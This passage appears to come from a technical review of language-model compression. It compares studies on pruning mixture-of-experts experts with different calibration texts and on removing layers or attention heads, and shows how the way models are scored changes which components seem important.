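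The tests explain another part of the difference in results. Salim and colleagues used exam questions and maths problems, Kim and colleagues used five multiple-choice benchmarks, and neither group tested programming when comparing calibration texts. On multiple-choice questions alone, ERNIE would also have looked insensitive to the calibration text, because its score varied by only 0.021.

Code differs from multiple choice partly because the model has to write a long answer, and a single mistake can make the whole answer wrong. This can't be the only reason code suffered, because maths problems also take long answers, and Qwen3 could still solve them after calibration on web text. Pruning had probably removed experts that mattered specifically for code.

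Retraining can repair the damage from a poor choice. Before training their models, Kim and colleagues found large differences in perplexity between ways of merging the chosen experts. With one scoring method, perplexity ranged from about 2,000 to 6,300, but after training the gap shrank to about three. Retraining may also shrink differences due to calibration text. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues retrained their models, so any damage remained.

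Languages may also share experts in a way that code and prose do not. Salim and colleagues suggest that the experts that matter for reasoning and knowledge are largely the same in every language, though they did not measure which experts the router picked for each one. Such sharing would explain why English could stand in for Chinese, but it gives no reason to expect that web pages can stand in for code.

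Redundancy between experts is harder to assess. Developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly, and Salim and colleagues argue that this leaves experts with overlapping functions. If several experts are interchangeable, pruning with two different calibration sets can remove different experts and produce equally good models, just as two circuits with different structures can perform the same function.

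But pruning can also keep duplicate experts and remove specialists, as Kim and colleagues prove with a constructed example. Their example has 15 equally common inputs and 15 experts, of which eight can be kept. Eight of the experts are identical and respond to the same eight inputs, while seven specialists each respond to one of the other inputs. A score based on average output is higher for the duplicates, so ranking by it keeps all eight and leaves seven inputs without an expert. Keeping one duplicate and the seven specialists would cover every input.

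Their experiments are consistent with this. Choosing experts by how often the router used them gave models with an average accuracy of about 37%. Scores that ignored frequency, and so were more likely to keep rarely used specialists, gave 40% to 41%. Adding a penalty for overlap between the chosen experts gave 42% to 43%. When Kim and colleagues kept only as many experts per layer as the original model uses for each token, the gap between the best and worst scoring methods was smaller in models with fewer experts. It was 7.1 points for Qwen3, 4.3 for a model with 64 experts and 1.6 for gpt-oss-20b. Having fewer experts may be one reason why gpt-oss-20b seems less sensitive to how experts are chosen, though the models also differ in other ways.

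The most informative missing experiment is to calibrate gpt-oss-20b on web text, remove half of its experts, and test it on programming. If the code score barely dropped, the disagreement would probably be due to the model, whereas a sharp fall would mean it was probably due to the tests.

### Layers

Engineers can also remove whole layers. Earlier work had found that the deeper layers of language models contribute little and that a model can often do without some of them. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, tested whether this depends on how the model is evaluated. They removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and plotted the loss in accuracy against the removed layer's position.

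In their most useful comparison, they scored the model on the same MMLU questions both by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers and by letting it write until it reached an answer. When they compared probabilities, removing the earliest layers caused most of the damage. When the model had to write, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. How important a deep layer appears can therefore depend on how the same exam is scored.

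One reason may be that errors accumulate in a written answer. If removing a layer causes a mistake that makes the answer wrong at 1% of tokens, an answer of 200 tokens has a 13% chance of avoiding one. Errors can't accumulate this way when the model only compares the probabilities of four answers, because it doesn't write one itself.

The task matters too. The table gives their main results for different tasks.

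| Task | Scoring | Where removing a layer did most damage | Largest fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | Probabilities | Early layers | About 0.3 |
| Maths questions with answer options (MathQA) | Probabilities | Early layers, with some damage in the middle | About 0.06 |
| Looking up a value from its key | Probabilities | First few layers | About 0.8 |
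| School maths problems (GSM8K), Qwen3-8B | Written answer | Particular layers, including 6, 23 and 35 | More than 0.5 |

The first three rows are for Llama-3.1-8B. Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. The table can't fully support this, because the reasoning task in the last row is also the only one with written answers. MathQA better separates the effect of reasoning from that of scoring, since it requires reasoning but is scored using probabilities. Removing layers hurt performance at greater depths on MathQA than on HellaSwag, but the largest drops on MathQA were small. Much of the apparent difference between reasoning and knowledge may therefore come from how the tasks were scored.

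The pattern also varies between models. On GSM8K with worked reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B was highly sensitive to the removal of shallow and middle layers, with drops of 0.6 or more. A version trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model was slightly more robust to the removal of deeper layers but had the same weakness in its shallow and middle layers. The claim that reasoning depends on deep layers therefore fits some results for Qwen3-8B but does not fit the Llama results well.

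A test suite made up mostly of multiple-choice questions can mislead an engineer who is choosing which layers to remove. If removing a layer lowers the score on written maths by 50 points and leaves the scores on nine multiple-choice tests unchanged, the average loss is only five points. Removing a layer that lowers every score by six points looks worse, although the model would still be able to do maths.

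A whole layer may be too coarse a unit to remove. Song and colleagues removed the attention heads in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B one at a time. Removing certain heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 0.6, while removing most of the others made little or no difference. The layer's importance for these problems seems to come from a few heads. An engineer might be able to keep those heads and remove much of the rest, but removing heads one at a time can't establish this, because the remaining heads may compensate for a single missing one.
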